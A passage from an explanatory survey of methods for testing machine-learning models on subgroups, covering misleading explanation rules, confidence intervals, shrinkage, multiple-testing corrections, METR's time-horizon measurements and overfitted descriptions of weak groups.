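| Second set of rules | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third set of rules | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are far too large to be explained by the small sample. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. The first and third sets led students to trust the classifier even though the researchers had warned them that the rules showed correlations, not causes. The fidelity figures could not have helped them, because the third set's fidelity was within a percentage point of the second's.

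Lakkaraju and Bastani built the misleading rules on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show how often a program would produce such rules by accident. It could easily happen with BETA, because none of its five terms rewards naming the features that the model uses. If rules based on postcode fit as well as rules based on race and are shorter, BETA will choose the postcode rules.

The researchers propose two remedies. The first is to let people query the model. With MUSE, a judge can ask how the classifier treats defendants of different races, and the program will put race in the outer conditions. Of six other students who could explore the classifier this way, one trusted it. This remedy depends on somebody suspecting that race matters and on the data recording it.

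The second remedy, which the researchers did not test, is to look for causes. A tester who can run the model can change the recorded race in each defendant's file, leave everything else alone, and count how many outputs change. In the proof's example, this means creating inputs in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. The data contain no such inputs, but the account and the model would give different answers on them. The test would still miss a model that ignores the race column but relies on postcodes.

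### Whether the same regions come back

A program may divide the inputs differently when it runs again or receives a slightly different sample. Meng and colleagues ran CohEx several times on the same data and compared the groupings on a scale where 100% means identical and 0% means no more alike than chance would produce. CohEx scored between 33% and 44% on three tasks, which the researchers list as a limitation. REPID, which divides the data with a tree, scored 47% on one task and 100% on the other two. A tree built by fixed steps should produce the same groups each time it runs on the same data, so the 100% scores don't show that REPID would produce similar groups from a new sample.

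Trees can change a great deal from one run to the next. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) reports an experiment in which a program built a tree 100 times to explain a model trained on breast-cancer data. The most common tree appeared in only 11% of the runs. It split first on the radius of the cell nuclei, while the next most common tree split first on their perimeter. These two measurements are closely related, so the trees may have put most patients in similar regions while giving doctors different descriptions of those regions. The paper proposes drawing more inputs, up to 100,000, until a statistical test shows that one split is better than its rivals. These inputs are easy to get because the model labels them. With this method, the most common tree appeared in 94% of the runs.

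How a program chooses its splits also matters. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) compares four programs that fit a formula in each region. SLIM and GUIDE performed well in most tests, but their results were often less stable than those of MOB and CTree, and their trees sometimes varied greatly in size. GLEAMS chooses its splits with a variant of MOB.

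More regions generally mean less stability. Cheng and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which an input belongs to whichever of $K$ regimes gives it the highest score. If random noise of size $\sigma$ disturbs the input, the probability that it lands in a different regime is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m}{2\sigma b}-\sqrt{2\ln(K-1)}\right)_{+}^{2}\right)$$

where $m$ is the winning regime's lead over the next one, $b$ limits the size of the weights in the scores, and the plus sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero. If $m/(2\sigma b)$ is 5, the limit is 1.5% with 10 regimes and 19% with 150. Each regime also has fewer cases from which to estimate its formula. REALM had 13,209 Californian census areas to learn from, or about 88 for each of its 150 regimes. On the bike rentals, it predicted better with 10 regimes than with the 50 that the researchers used in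 their main comparison.

*Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that an unstable tree may reveal more about the data used to build it than about the model it is meant to explain. A tester can guard against this by repeating the division on resampled data and reporting only the regions that recur. The paper adds that chance matters less when the tree replaces the model, because the tree then determines the predictions, however it was built. The same holds for REALM, although an operator who has learned its regimes may have to learn new ones each time somebody retrains it.

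## How precisely a group's score can be known

Even if a group stays fixed, its score will change from one test set to the next because each set contains different images. The invented pedestrian detector was right on 140 of 200 rainy-night images, but on another 200 it might have been right on 131 or 148. The 70% is therefore an estimate of the detector's true score, which is the share it would get right of all possible rainy-night images.

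A confidence interval gives a range of plausible true scores. Testers usually compute a 95% interval, which means that if they repeated the test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true score. For a share $\hat p$ of right answers on $n$ images, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

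where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler formula $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ works well for large groups but poorly for small ones. For nine right answers out of ten, it gives 71% to 109%, while the Wilson interval is 60% to 98%.

Suppose that ten of the rainy-night images show a child, and that the detector is right on five of them.

| Group | Right | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
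| Dry day | 6,860 of 7,000 | 98% | 97.6% to 98.3% |
| Rainy day | 1,425 of 1,500 | 95% | 93.8% to 96.0% |
| Dry night | 1,196 of 1,300 | 92% | 90.4% to 93.4% |
| Rainy night | 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |
| Children on rainy nights | 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |

The detector is clearly worse on rainy nights than in the other three conditions. The test shows very little about how well it detects children. The detector might be wrong about three quarters of them, or it might do slightly better on them than on rainy nights in general.

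Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many images. A tester would need about 2,000 rainy-night images to know the rainy-night score to within two points either way. Rainy-night images make up 2% of the data, so a tester who collects images at random would need about 100,000 to get that many. Photographing rainy nights specifically would take much less work.

The calculation assumes that the tester chose the group before seeing its score, since a group picked because it scored badly will tend to do better on new data. It also assumes that each image is a separate piece of evidence. If all 200 rainy-night images came from five drives, they would cover only five sets of lighting and traffic conditions, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the calculated one.

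*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* uses data from a study of five companies' speech-recognition systems, with 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender together affected the error rate beyond their separate effects. When they first averaged each speaker's recordings, the intervals became much wider and that evidence disappeared, though the separate effects of race and gender remained.

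### Testing whether groups differ

With many groups, some will look bad by chance. If a tester checks 32 groups at the usual 5% significance level and none of them really differs, one or two will appear to differ. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents a free program for medical images that handles both this problem and the intervals. The user sets a minimum group size and the largest number of attributes to combine.

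For each group, meval measures the difference from a comparison group, then shuffles the cases between the two many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large. The program then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. With 32 groups, the smallest must be below 5%/32, or about 0.16%, the next below 5%/31, and so on until one fails.

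Comparing every pair of 32 groups would take 496 tests, so meval compares each group only with its opposite. The opposite of women under 25 is men aged 25 or over, which leaves out young men and older women. Comparing opposites makes the result harder to interpret. For the detector, meval would compare rainy nights with dry days, and a large difference could come from darkness alone.

Sutariya and Petersen tried the program on a model that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. The model's accuracy differed significantly between groups, but its ability to rank malignant lesions above benign ones did not. They attribute the differences in accuracy mainly to how common malignant lesions were in each group. Even a model that labels every lesion benign is usually right in a group where malignant lesions are rare.

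Their second case was a model that reads chest X-rays. To avoid tiny groups, they built the test set by drawing 35 positive cases of each diagnosis from each of five racial groups, or all the available cases if there were fewer than 35. The model ranked patients about equally well in all five groups, but because it used a single threshold for calling a patient healthy, it wrongly labelled patients as having no disease more often in some groups than in others. A tester who looked only at the ranking would have missed this difference.

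When groups are small, finding no significant difference between them is weak evidence that they are equal. In the structured regression study, researchers found no detectable variation between groups in how often a hospital model missed high-risk patients, but the intervals were so wide that the researchers drew no conclusion about whether the model performed equally well across groups.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

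A tester who can't collect more images of children can use what the other groups reveal. If the detector's scores for most kinds of pedestrian lie near 70% on rainy nights, a score of 50% on ten images is probably partly bad luck. Statisticians call this "borrowing strength". The simplest version, shrinkage, moves each group's score towards the pooled score of all the groups:

$$\text{estimate}=w\times\text{group score}+(1-w)\times\text{pooled score},\qquad w=\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2/n}$$

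Here $t^2$ is the variance of the true scores between groups, $s^2$ is the variance of single results within a group, and $n$ is the number of images in the group. The weight $w$ on the group's own score is high when the group is large or when the true scores differ a lot between groups.

Suppose that the true scores of groups on rainy nights typically differ from the pooled 70% by ten points, so $t$ is 0.1. Single results are right or wrong, so $s^2$ is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For the ten images of children,

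$$w=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.021}\approx 0.32$$

and the estimate is 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 70%, or about 64%. With 200 images, $w$ would be 0.90 and the estimate would stay close to the group's own score. In practice the tester has to estimate $t$ as well, by measuring how much the observed scores vary and subtracting the variation that chance would produce.

Shrinkage reduces the error on average. If the assumed value of $t$ is right, the typical error for a group of ten images falls from 14 points to 8. But the error grows for the groups furthest from the average. Suppose the detector's true score for children is 30%. The unadjusted score from ten images would average about 30%, but shrinkage raises that average to 57%. The typical error for this group rises from 14 points to 27, and it nearly always makes the detector look safer than it is.

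The estimate also depends on which score the tester pulls it towards. The 70% for rainy nights includes images without pedestrians, on which the detector is nearly always right. On rainy nights it finds only 21 of the 80 pedestrians, or 26%. Every image of a child contains a pedestrian, so 26% is the better score to pull towards. With the same weight, the estimate for children then becomes 34% instead of 64%.

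### Structured regression and SureMap

Two methods choose a separate target for each group based on its attributes. Structured regression, from the paper that analysed the speech recordings, estimates each group's score by adding up contributions. In its main test, on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days, there is a contribution for race, one for age and one for gender. A further one belongs only to the particular combination. The formula can also use other features, such as how often patients in the group had been in hospital before. The method chooses the contributions $\theta$ that minimise

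$$\sum_a\frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi^a-Z_a\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

where $Z_a$ is the observed score of group $a$, $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of that score, and $\phi^a$ lists the group's features. The last term penalises large contributions. With $\lambda$ at zero, every group keeps its observed score, and with a very large $\lambda$ every group gets the same one. The method picks a value in between by checking how well each setting predicts data left out of the fit.

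The researchers had about 74,000 hospital admissions, enough to treat the scores on all of them as the true scores. They then drew samples of 5,000 and used them to estimate the scores for 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients in the sample, and one, Hispanic women over 80, had only six. Structured regression was much more accurate than the observed scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true scores about as often as they should.

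Simple shrinkage with the weight $w$ did almost as well as structured regression, which tended to be better for the small groups and marginally worse for the large ones. The main reasons to use structured regression, the more complicated method, are that it provides confidence intervals and can test whether attributes combine in unexpected ways.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar sum of contributions but tunes it with a formula from classical statistics that estimates the method's error from the observed scores, so it doesn't need to set data aside. In tests on hospital records and on a language model that guessed people's incomes, it was significantly more accurate than structured regression and simpler methods. On speech recognition, it was about as accurate as an older form of shrinkage.

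SureMap can also use statistics from other organisations that use the same model. They need to share only group averages, group sizes and an estimate of the variance, so individual records stay private to each organisation. Khodak and colleagues trained an income model on data from California and evaluated it in 49 other states and Puerto Rico, using a tenth of the available data. Sharing results typically halved the error and improved the estimates in 48 of the 50 places. Data from one other organisation were enough to improve the estimates.

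These results are averages over groups, and an average can improve while the estimate for one unusual group gets worse. Khodak and colleagues also had to leave out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data, because nobody knew their true scores, so the tests provide little evidence about the rarest groups. They warn that SureMap makes groups look more alike than they are, which could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness, and they urge users to check the confidence intervals too. Reporting the observed score beside the adjusted one also shows readers how much the method changed it.

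### Artificial test cases

Another way to add members to a small group is to generate artificial ones. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on the real test set so that it produces new examples resembling the real ones. The tester can then generate as many members of the small group as they want and run the model being tested on them.

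The generator has seen only the same few real cases from the small group, but van Breugel and colleagues argue that it learns patterns from the whole test set, such as how age relates to income, and applies them to that group, which is another form of borrowing strength. On tables of medical and financial records, the average error for groups defined by two attributes was 11.9 with artificial data and 20.3 with the real test data alone.

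The generator may carry over a pattern that doesn't hold in the small group. Suppose the detector misses children on rainy nights because their raincoats reflect headlights, and only two of the ten real images show this. A generator trained mostly on images of adults and dry weather may produce children without the reflections, and the detector will do well on them. With 10,000 such images, the Wilson interval would be less than two percentage points wide, but it would apply to the detector's score on generated children, not real ones.

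Van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and use the disagreement between them to form an interval for the score. In their tests, these intervals contained the true score more often than intervals from real data alone. But generators trained on the same ten images can all miss the same thing, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when a group has only a few real cases. For the detector, artificial images are more useful for finding possible failures than for certifying a score. A tester can then look for those failures on real roads.

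### METR's long tasks

A prominent measurement of AI progress has the same difficulty with small groups. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. Its main figure is the 50% time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to the agent's results on tasks of all lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Results on short tasks therefore affect the estimate for long ones.

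METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the previous set. A success rate of 50% on 31 tasks has an interval of about 33% to 67%. METR runs each agent six times per task, but repeats add less information than new tasks would. For example, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

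The intervals for strong agents are correspondingly wide. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The agent had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where it would start to fail. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

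With so little data at the top, the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst fits the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in one setting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. The human times are also uncertain. By one estimate in the same post, allowing for this would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

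The shape of the curve also matters. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption for the same number of tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

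The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. An error that affects all models equally does not change the trend, but one that grows with task length would. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

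METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes tasks that require judgement, on which the models did worse. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A curve fitted to coding tasks could not have predicted this, however many coding tasks METR had used.

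## Overfitted descriptions: weaknesses that vanish on new data

Confidence intervals assume that the tester chose the group before seeing its score, but search programs score thousands of groups and return the worst.

Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of input, and that a tester checks 1,000 separate groups of 50 cases. A group will contain five errors on average, but chance makes the number vary. The probability of ten or more is

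$$\sum_{k=10}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{50-k}\approx 0.025$$

so about 25 groups will score 80% or less. These 25 will average 79%, and the worst will probably score about 74%. On 50 new cases each, they will average 90% again, because the model was never weak on them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

A group's description is overfitted if it fits the cases used in the search but not new ones. Engineers who trust such a description may collect training data for a weakness that doesn't exist.

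Usually some of the groups that look weak really are. Suppose the model's true score is 70% in ten of the 1,000 groups and 90% in the rest. A cut-off of 80% flags nearly all ten, but also about 24 of the others, so roughly seven in ten of the groups on the tester's list are false positives.

### Star signs in a heart trial

Medical researchers have the same problem when they look for groups of patients who respond differently to a drug. Their standard warning comes from ISIS-2, published in 1988, which tested aspirin in more than 17,000 people with heart attacks. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the patients on aspirin had died, compared with 11.8% of those on a placebo.

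SHEU's *Astrology, aspirin and your heart* retells a radio interview with Richard Peto, one of the researchers. The editors or reviewers at *The Lancet* had asked for separate results for different kinds of patient. Peto objected in principle, but his team agreed and added an analysis of its own by star sign. The medical article *Current misconception 3* gives the numbers of deaths:

| Star sign | Deaths, aspirin | Deaths, placebo |
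|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin seemed slightly harmful for people born under Gemini or Libra, with a 9% increase in mortality that was not significant. For everyone else it seemed to reduce mortality by 28%, and for Capricorns it seemed to halve it. (A version of the table from EBCTCG, a group that pools breast-cancer trials, has 564 deaths instead of 654, but only 654 gives the right total.)

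EBCTCG adds an example from an earlier trial, ISIS-1, which tested the heart drug atenolol. For deaths in the first day or so, the benefit was significant only among patients born under Leo, whose mortality seemed to fall by 71%. A small change in the outcome, to deaths in the first week, made the benefit significant only among Scorpios.

In ISIS-2, chance hid a real benefit in two groups. Chance can likewise make a model's weak group look normal, so a search that produces false groups will also miss some real ones. Such a mistake can last for decades. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 study of 585 patients, 179 of them women, which suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply). American regulators approved aspirin for this use only in men, and didn't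 include women until 1998.

Few people would believe the star-sign result, but a difference between men and women sounds plausible. So does a weakness on "rainy nights", and a tester can easily think of a reason why a detector would fail on them. This plausibility makes a false group harder to recognise.

Doctors can test such a finding with a new trial. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* gives two examples, both from pooled results of earlier trials. One analysis suggested that the drug alteplase worked when given three to four and a half hours after a stroke, and a new trial confirmed it. Another suggested that glyceryl trinitrate worked when given within six hours, but a later trial did not show a benefit.

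### What each remedy costs

The simplest correction for many tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 groups, the usual 5% becomes 0.005%, and a group of 50 must contain at least 16 errors to be reported as a weakness. This keeps the probability of reporting any false weakness below 5%.

A tester may be willing to accept a few false groups in a long list. The false discovery rate is the average share of false groups among those reported. To keep it below a limit $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure orders the p-values of all $L$ groups from smallest to largest and finds the largest $r$ for which

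$$p_{(r)}\le \frac{r}{L}\,q$$

It then reports the first $r$ groups. The more groups have very small p-values, the easier it becomes for the next one to qualify.

The table compares these corrections with a check on new data, using the example with ten real weak groups. The values are averages over many repetitions. For Benjamini–Hochberg, $q$ is 10% and the cut-off is the one the procedure would usually reach.

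| Method | Score needed to report a group | Real weak groups found, of 10 | False groups reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80% or less | 9.6 | 24.3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 72% or less | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Bonferroni | 68% or less | 4.3 | 0.02 |
| Search on 50 cases, check on 50 new ones | 80% or less both times | 9.2 | 0.6 |
| Search on 25 cases, check on the other 25 | 80% or less both times | 8.3 | 9.5 |

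Checking each group on 50 new cases gives the best list but takes twice as much data. If a tester instead splits the existing 50 cases in half, more than half of the groups on the list are not really weak, unless the groups must pass a stricter test on the second half. The corrections need no extra data, but they miss from a third to more than half of the real weak groups.

The corrections also require the tester to know how many groups the search considered, which nobody knows if a person browsed clusters or a language model suggested the groups. A check on new data works no matter how the tester found the group.

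A weakness that passes a corrected test can also look larger than it is. In the example, the real weak groups that pass Bonferroni's test average 64% on the search data, although their true score is 70%, because groups that scored above 68% did not pass. The score given to an operator should therefore come from new data, even when the weakness is certainly real.

*SubROC* (2025) finds groups where a yes/no classifier does unusually well or badly, using both a data split and a correction for multiple testing. It searches one part of the data, then compares each group it finds with 1,000 random samples from the other part. The samples match the group's size and proportion of positive cases, so a group doesn't stand out merely because positive cases are rare in it. The correction then needs to cover only the groups the search returned. SubROC uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which is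 stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg but remains valid however much the groups overlap.

### Alpha-investing in Slice Finder

Slice Finder tests groups one after another, and its user can ask for more at any time, so the total number of tests is unknown when it starts. Chung and colleagues therefore chose alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error as a budget. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) gives the rule. The budget, or wealth, starts at $W_0=\alpha$ in the simplest case, and after test $j$ at significance level $\alpha_j$ it becomes

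$$W_j=\begin{cases}W_{j-1}+\omega & \text{if the group passes}\\[4pt] W_{j-1}-\dfrac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

where the reward $\omega$ is at most $\alpha$. The wealth can never fall below zero.

Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\omega$ are both 0.05. A tester who stakes all the wealth on the first group can test it at a level of 4.8%. If the group passes, the wealth rises to 0.10, and the next group can be tested at the easier level of 9.1%. If it fails, no wealth is left and testing stops. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) uses the term "alpha-death" for running out of wealth in this way. Staking a tenth of the starting wealth on each group would allow ten failures in a row, but each test would be at a level of only 0.5%.

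Slice Finder limits false discoveries with alpha-investing, and it uses its whole available error budget on each test. Chung and colleagues call this policy "Best-foot-forward" and defend it on the grounds that the program tests the largest groups first, whose weaknesses are the most likely to be real. On census data, alpha-investing identified the weak groups slightly more accurately than Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg.

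Slice Finder's use of this method has a flaw, however. The method's guarantee assumes that a group with no real weakness will pass a test at the 5% level only 5% of the time. But Slice Finder tests only the groups whose effect size has already reached the user's threshold on the same data. Of the 1,000 groups with a true score of 90%, a threshold of 0.28 keeps the 25 or so that scored 80% or less. All of them would pass a test at the 4.8% level, and each success would make the next test easier to pass. A user who asked for 25 groups would get 25 false ones. The tester can avoid this by using separate data for the significance test.

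Chung and colleagues did not test the census groups they listed for significance, because they assumed for simplicity that every group was significant. Chance can hardly explain a large difference among 14,065 married people, but the group of seven that their decision tree found would probably have failed even one uncorrected test.

### Checking error patterns with shuffled labels

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a procedure that directly estimates how large a difference chance can produce. It starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long. On half the test questions, it compares the model's error rates on questions with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes/no labels among the questions and repeats the comparison. These shuffled properties, or decoys, have no real connection with the errors,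 so any difference in error rate comes from chance.

JANUS uses the decoys to set a cut-off so that about 10% or fewer of the selected properties should be due to chance. It then checks those properties on the other half of the questions and reports a property only if the difference there has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

The researchers first tried JANUS on a task with a known difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a project's code in a set of linked tables. It was wrong on 65% of questions that required three lookups and 7.5% of those that required one. JANUS confirmed this pattern, although the difference shrank from 67 points in the first half of the data to 48 in the second.

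JANUS also ran on 115 questions from LongBench v2, a public benchmark about long documents, and confirmed nothing. In a separate analysis of the same questions, the most promising property was a high density of names and similar phrases. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions with this property in the first half of the data, but only 5 points lower in the second. SliceLine, which has no confirmation step, returned a group of these questions with a 93% error rate.

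The LongBench result is weak evidence that the model has no weaknesses there. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points only 3.8% of the time. The difference had to reach about 46 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time.

The decoys offered no advantage over standard tests either. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 8.5% of the LongBench runs. Benjamini–Hochberg, with the same check on the second half of the data, did so in 1.4%. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 roughly halved JANUS's rate.

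### True of the group but false of the model

A description can also fail on new data for a reason unrelated to how many groups the tester checked. The best evidence comes from the experiment in which Johnson and colleagues asked 15 computer-science students to describe groups of photographs.

The researchers trained an object detector on everyday photographs without planting any weaknesses. For each of five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot, and four sets of errors drawn at random, for 60 groups in all. Three students each saw 20 photographs from every group and described the group without knowing how it had been chosen, which gave 180 descriptions.

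The researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the same object by how well they matched each description, then looked through the top 80 for matches. They found fewer than 15 matches for 44 descriptions, which left 136 to test. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy fell by more than 20 points on the matching photographs.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Standard error (points) | Photographs that fitted, of 20 |
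|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The students found the groups from both programs easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted PlaneSpot's groups as well as they fitted Domino's. So a person looking at PlaneSpot's groups would have had little warning that about half of the descriptions were wrong.

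Across about 80 descriptions, the rank correlation between the number of photographs that matched a description and the drop in the detector's accuracy was only 0.08. With a sample this small, the true correlation could be as high as 0.3, which would still be weak.

All three students agreed on how to describe only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one they described as "broccoli on pizza". For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

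Johnson and colleagues suggest that the search programs pick out the failures from within a concept. Suppose the collection contains 400 photographs of broccoli on pizza, and the detector misses the broccoli in 80 of them (20%), the same rate as for broccoli in general. A program that looks for similar photographs with many errors may return 20 of the 400, including 16 of the failures. The description "broccoli on pizza" fits every photograph in that group, but the detector does no worse on broccoli on pizza than on broccoli in general.

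More data doesn't solve this problem, because 4,000 such photographs would include 800 failures, and the program could fill its group with them even more easily. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve it either. The probability of 16 or more failures in a random sample of 20 is about one in 70 million, so the group would still be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million comparisons.

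Splitting the data helps only if the tester uses the description to choose the new cases. Domino uses the detector's prediction to decide which group a photograph belongs to, and PlaneSpot uses the detector's confidence. If either program sorted the second half of the data, it could group the failures together again. The tester should instead gather new photographs of broccoli on pizza, without looking at the detector's output, and measure its accuracy on all of them.

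*GH-ESD* reduces the risk of overfitted descriptions by keeping a description only if errors become more common as objects fit it better. For example, if the detector did no worse on broccoli on pizza than on other broccoli, errors should not become more common as objects better fit the description "broccoli on pizza".

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Johnson study, which covered only one detector and simple objects. A radiologist looking at X-rays might describe the groups more accurately than a student looking at trains. The 44 untested descriptions had few matching photographs, so the results mostly leave out rare groups. With only 15 matching photographs, the standard error of the detector's accuracy is about 12 points, so some descriptions probably fell on the wrong side of the 20-point threshold.

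The matching photographs also came from the collection that the programs had searched, so the check was less independent than one on newly taken photographs. CLIP's ranking affected which photographs the researchers looked at, but the main findings held when they selected photographs in two other ways. Testing a description before acting on it is still good advice. Several students wanted to do this themselves, and one asked for a way to retrieve other photographs for the test. Johnson and colleagues suggest that such a tool should look for photographs that contradict the description, since people tend to notice the ones that support it.

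### New cases from a language model

When a model answers written requests, a tester can create new cases that fit a pattern by writing more requests. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, used this method to check patterns that language models had proposed about other models. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Another was to find requests for which an image generator draws too many cats of one colour.

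Researchers at Google DeepMind tested several existing search methods that rely on a language model's judgement instead of a statistical test. For each pattern a method proposed, they sent 100 new requests and checked whether the pattern held. The estimated false discovery rate was at least 40% for every method and close to 100% for the worst. The language model had often reported a general pattern based on a few striking answers.

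To filter out false patterns, Madras and colleagues spent half of the requests on the search and the other half on testing. They converted each pattern's p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that grows as the p-value shrinks:

$$E=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester fixes beforehand. An e-value is like the money held by someone who starts with one dollar and bets that the pattern is real. If there is no pattern, the average holding is at most one dollar. A tester who collects more answers can multiply the new e-value by the old one, which would not be valid with p-values.

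The filter, called eBH, orders the patterns from the largest e-value to the smallest. It reports the first $k$, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$\frac{k\,E^{[k]}}{K}\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where $E^{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value, $K$ is the number of patterns the tester has allowed for, and $\alpha$ is the limit on the false discovery rate. With 20 patterns and a limit of 10%, a single pattern needs an e-value of 200, but if ten qualify together, each needs only 20. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, an e-value of 20 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0006. The rule remains valid however closely the patterns are related.

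The filter brought the false discovery rate down to around the intended 10%, but the methods then found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of requests. Part of this loss comes from having to fix $K$ in advance. A tester who sets $K$ to 40 but tests only 20 patterns requires e-values twice as high as necessary.

Madras and colleagues therefore designed DISCO, which counts only the patterns it has tested. In its standard form, the part of the program that chooses what to test next receives only a rough grade of the evidence for each pattern so far, not the tested model's answers. Without this restriction, the number of patterns tested could depend on lucky results, and the guarantee would no longer hold. DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same limit on false discoveries.

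A confirmed pattern may still depend on how the program writes its requests. If it writes every recipe request as one formal sentence, a difference between French and English may not appear when people ask in their own words. Madras and colleagues leave this question to future work.

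## Rare failures that group averages hide

A group's score can mislead even if it stays the same on new data, because it averages over every kind of case in the group. The invented pedestrian detector was right on 6,860 of 7,000 dry-day images, or 98%. Suppose 40 of those images have a low sun shining into the camera, and the detector is right on only eight of them. Those 40 images lower its score only from 98.4% to 98%, so a driver who knows only the dry-day score can't tell that the detector fails four times out of five when the sun is low.

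Like rainy nights in the overall average, the low-sun images are too few to affect the score much. If a subset makes up a share $q$ of a group, it changes the group's score by

$$q\times(\text{score on the subset}-\text{score on the rest})$$

For low sun, $q$ is 0.57% and the difference is about 78 points, so the change is less than half a point. The 40 images are also only 0.4% of the test set, which is below SliceLine's default minimum size, so SliceLine would skip them.

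### Hidden stratification in medical images

Researchers call this problem hidden stratification when a labelled group contains distinct, unlabelled kinds of case that the model handles differently. The name comes from medicine, where a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in three ways and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

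In schema completion, an expert lists the kinds of cases in advance and labels the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The model detected 98.1% of the 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 "cervical" ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone.

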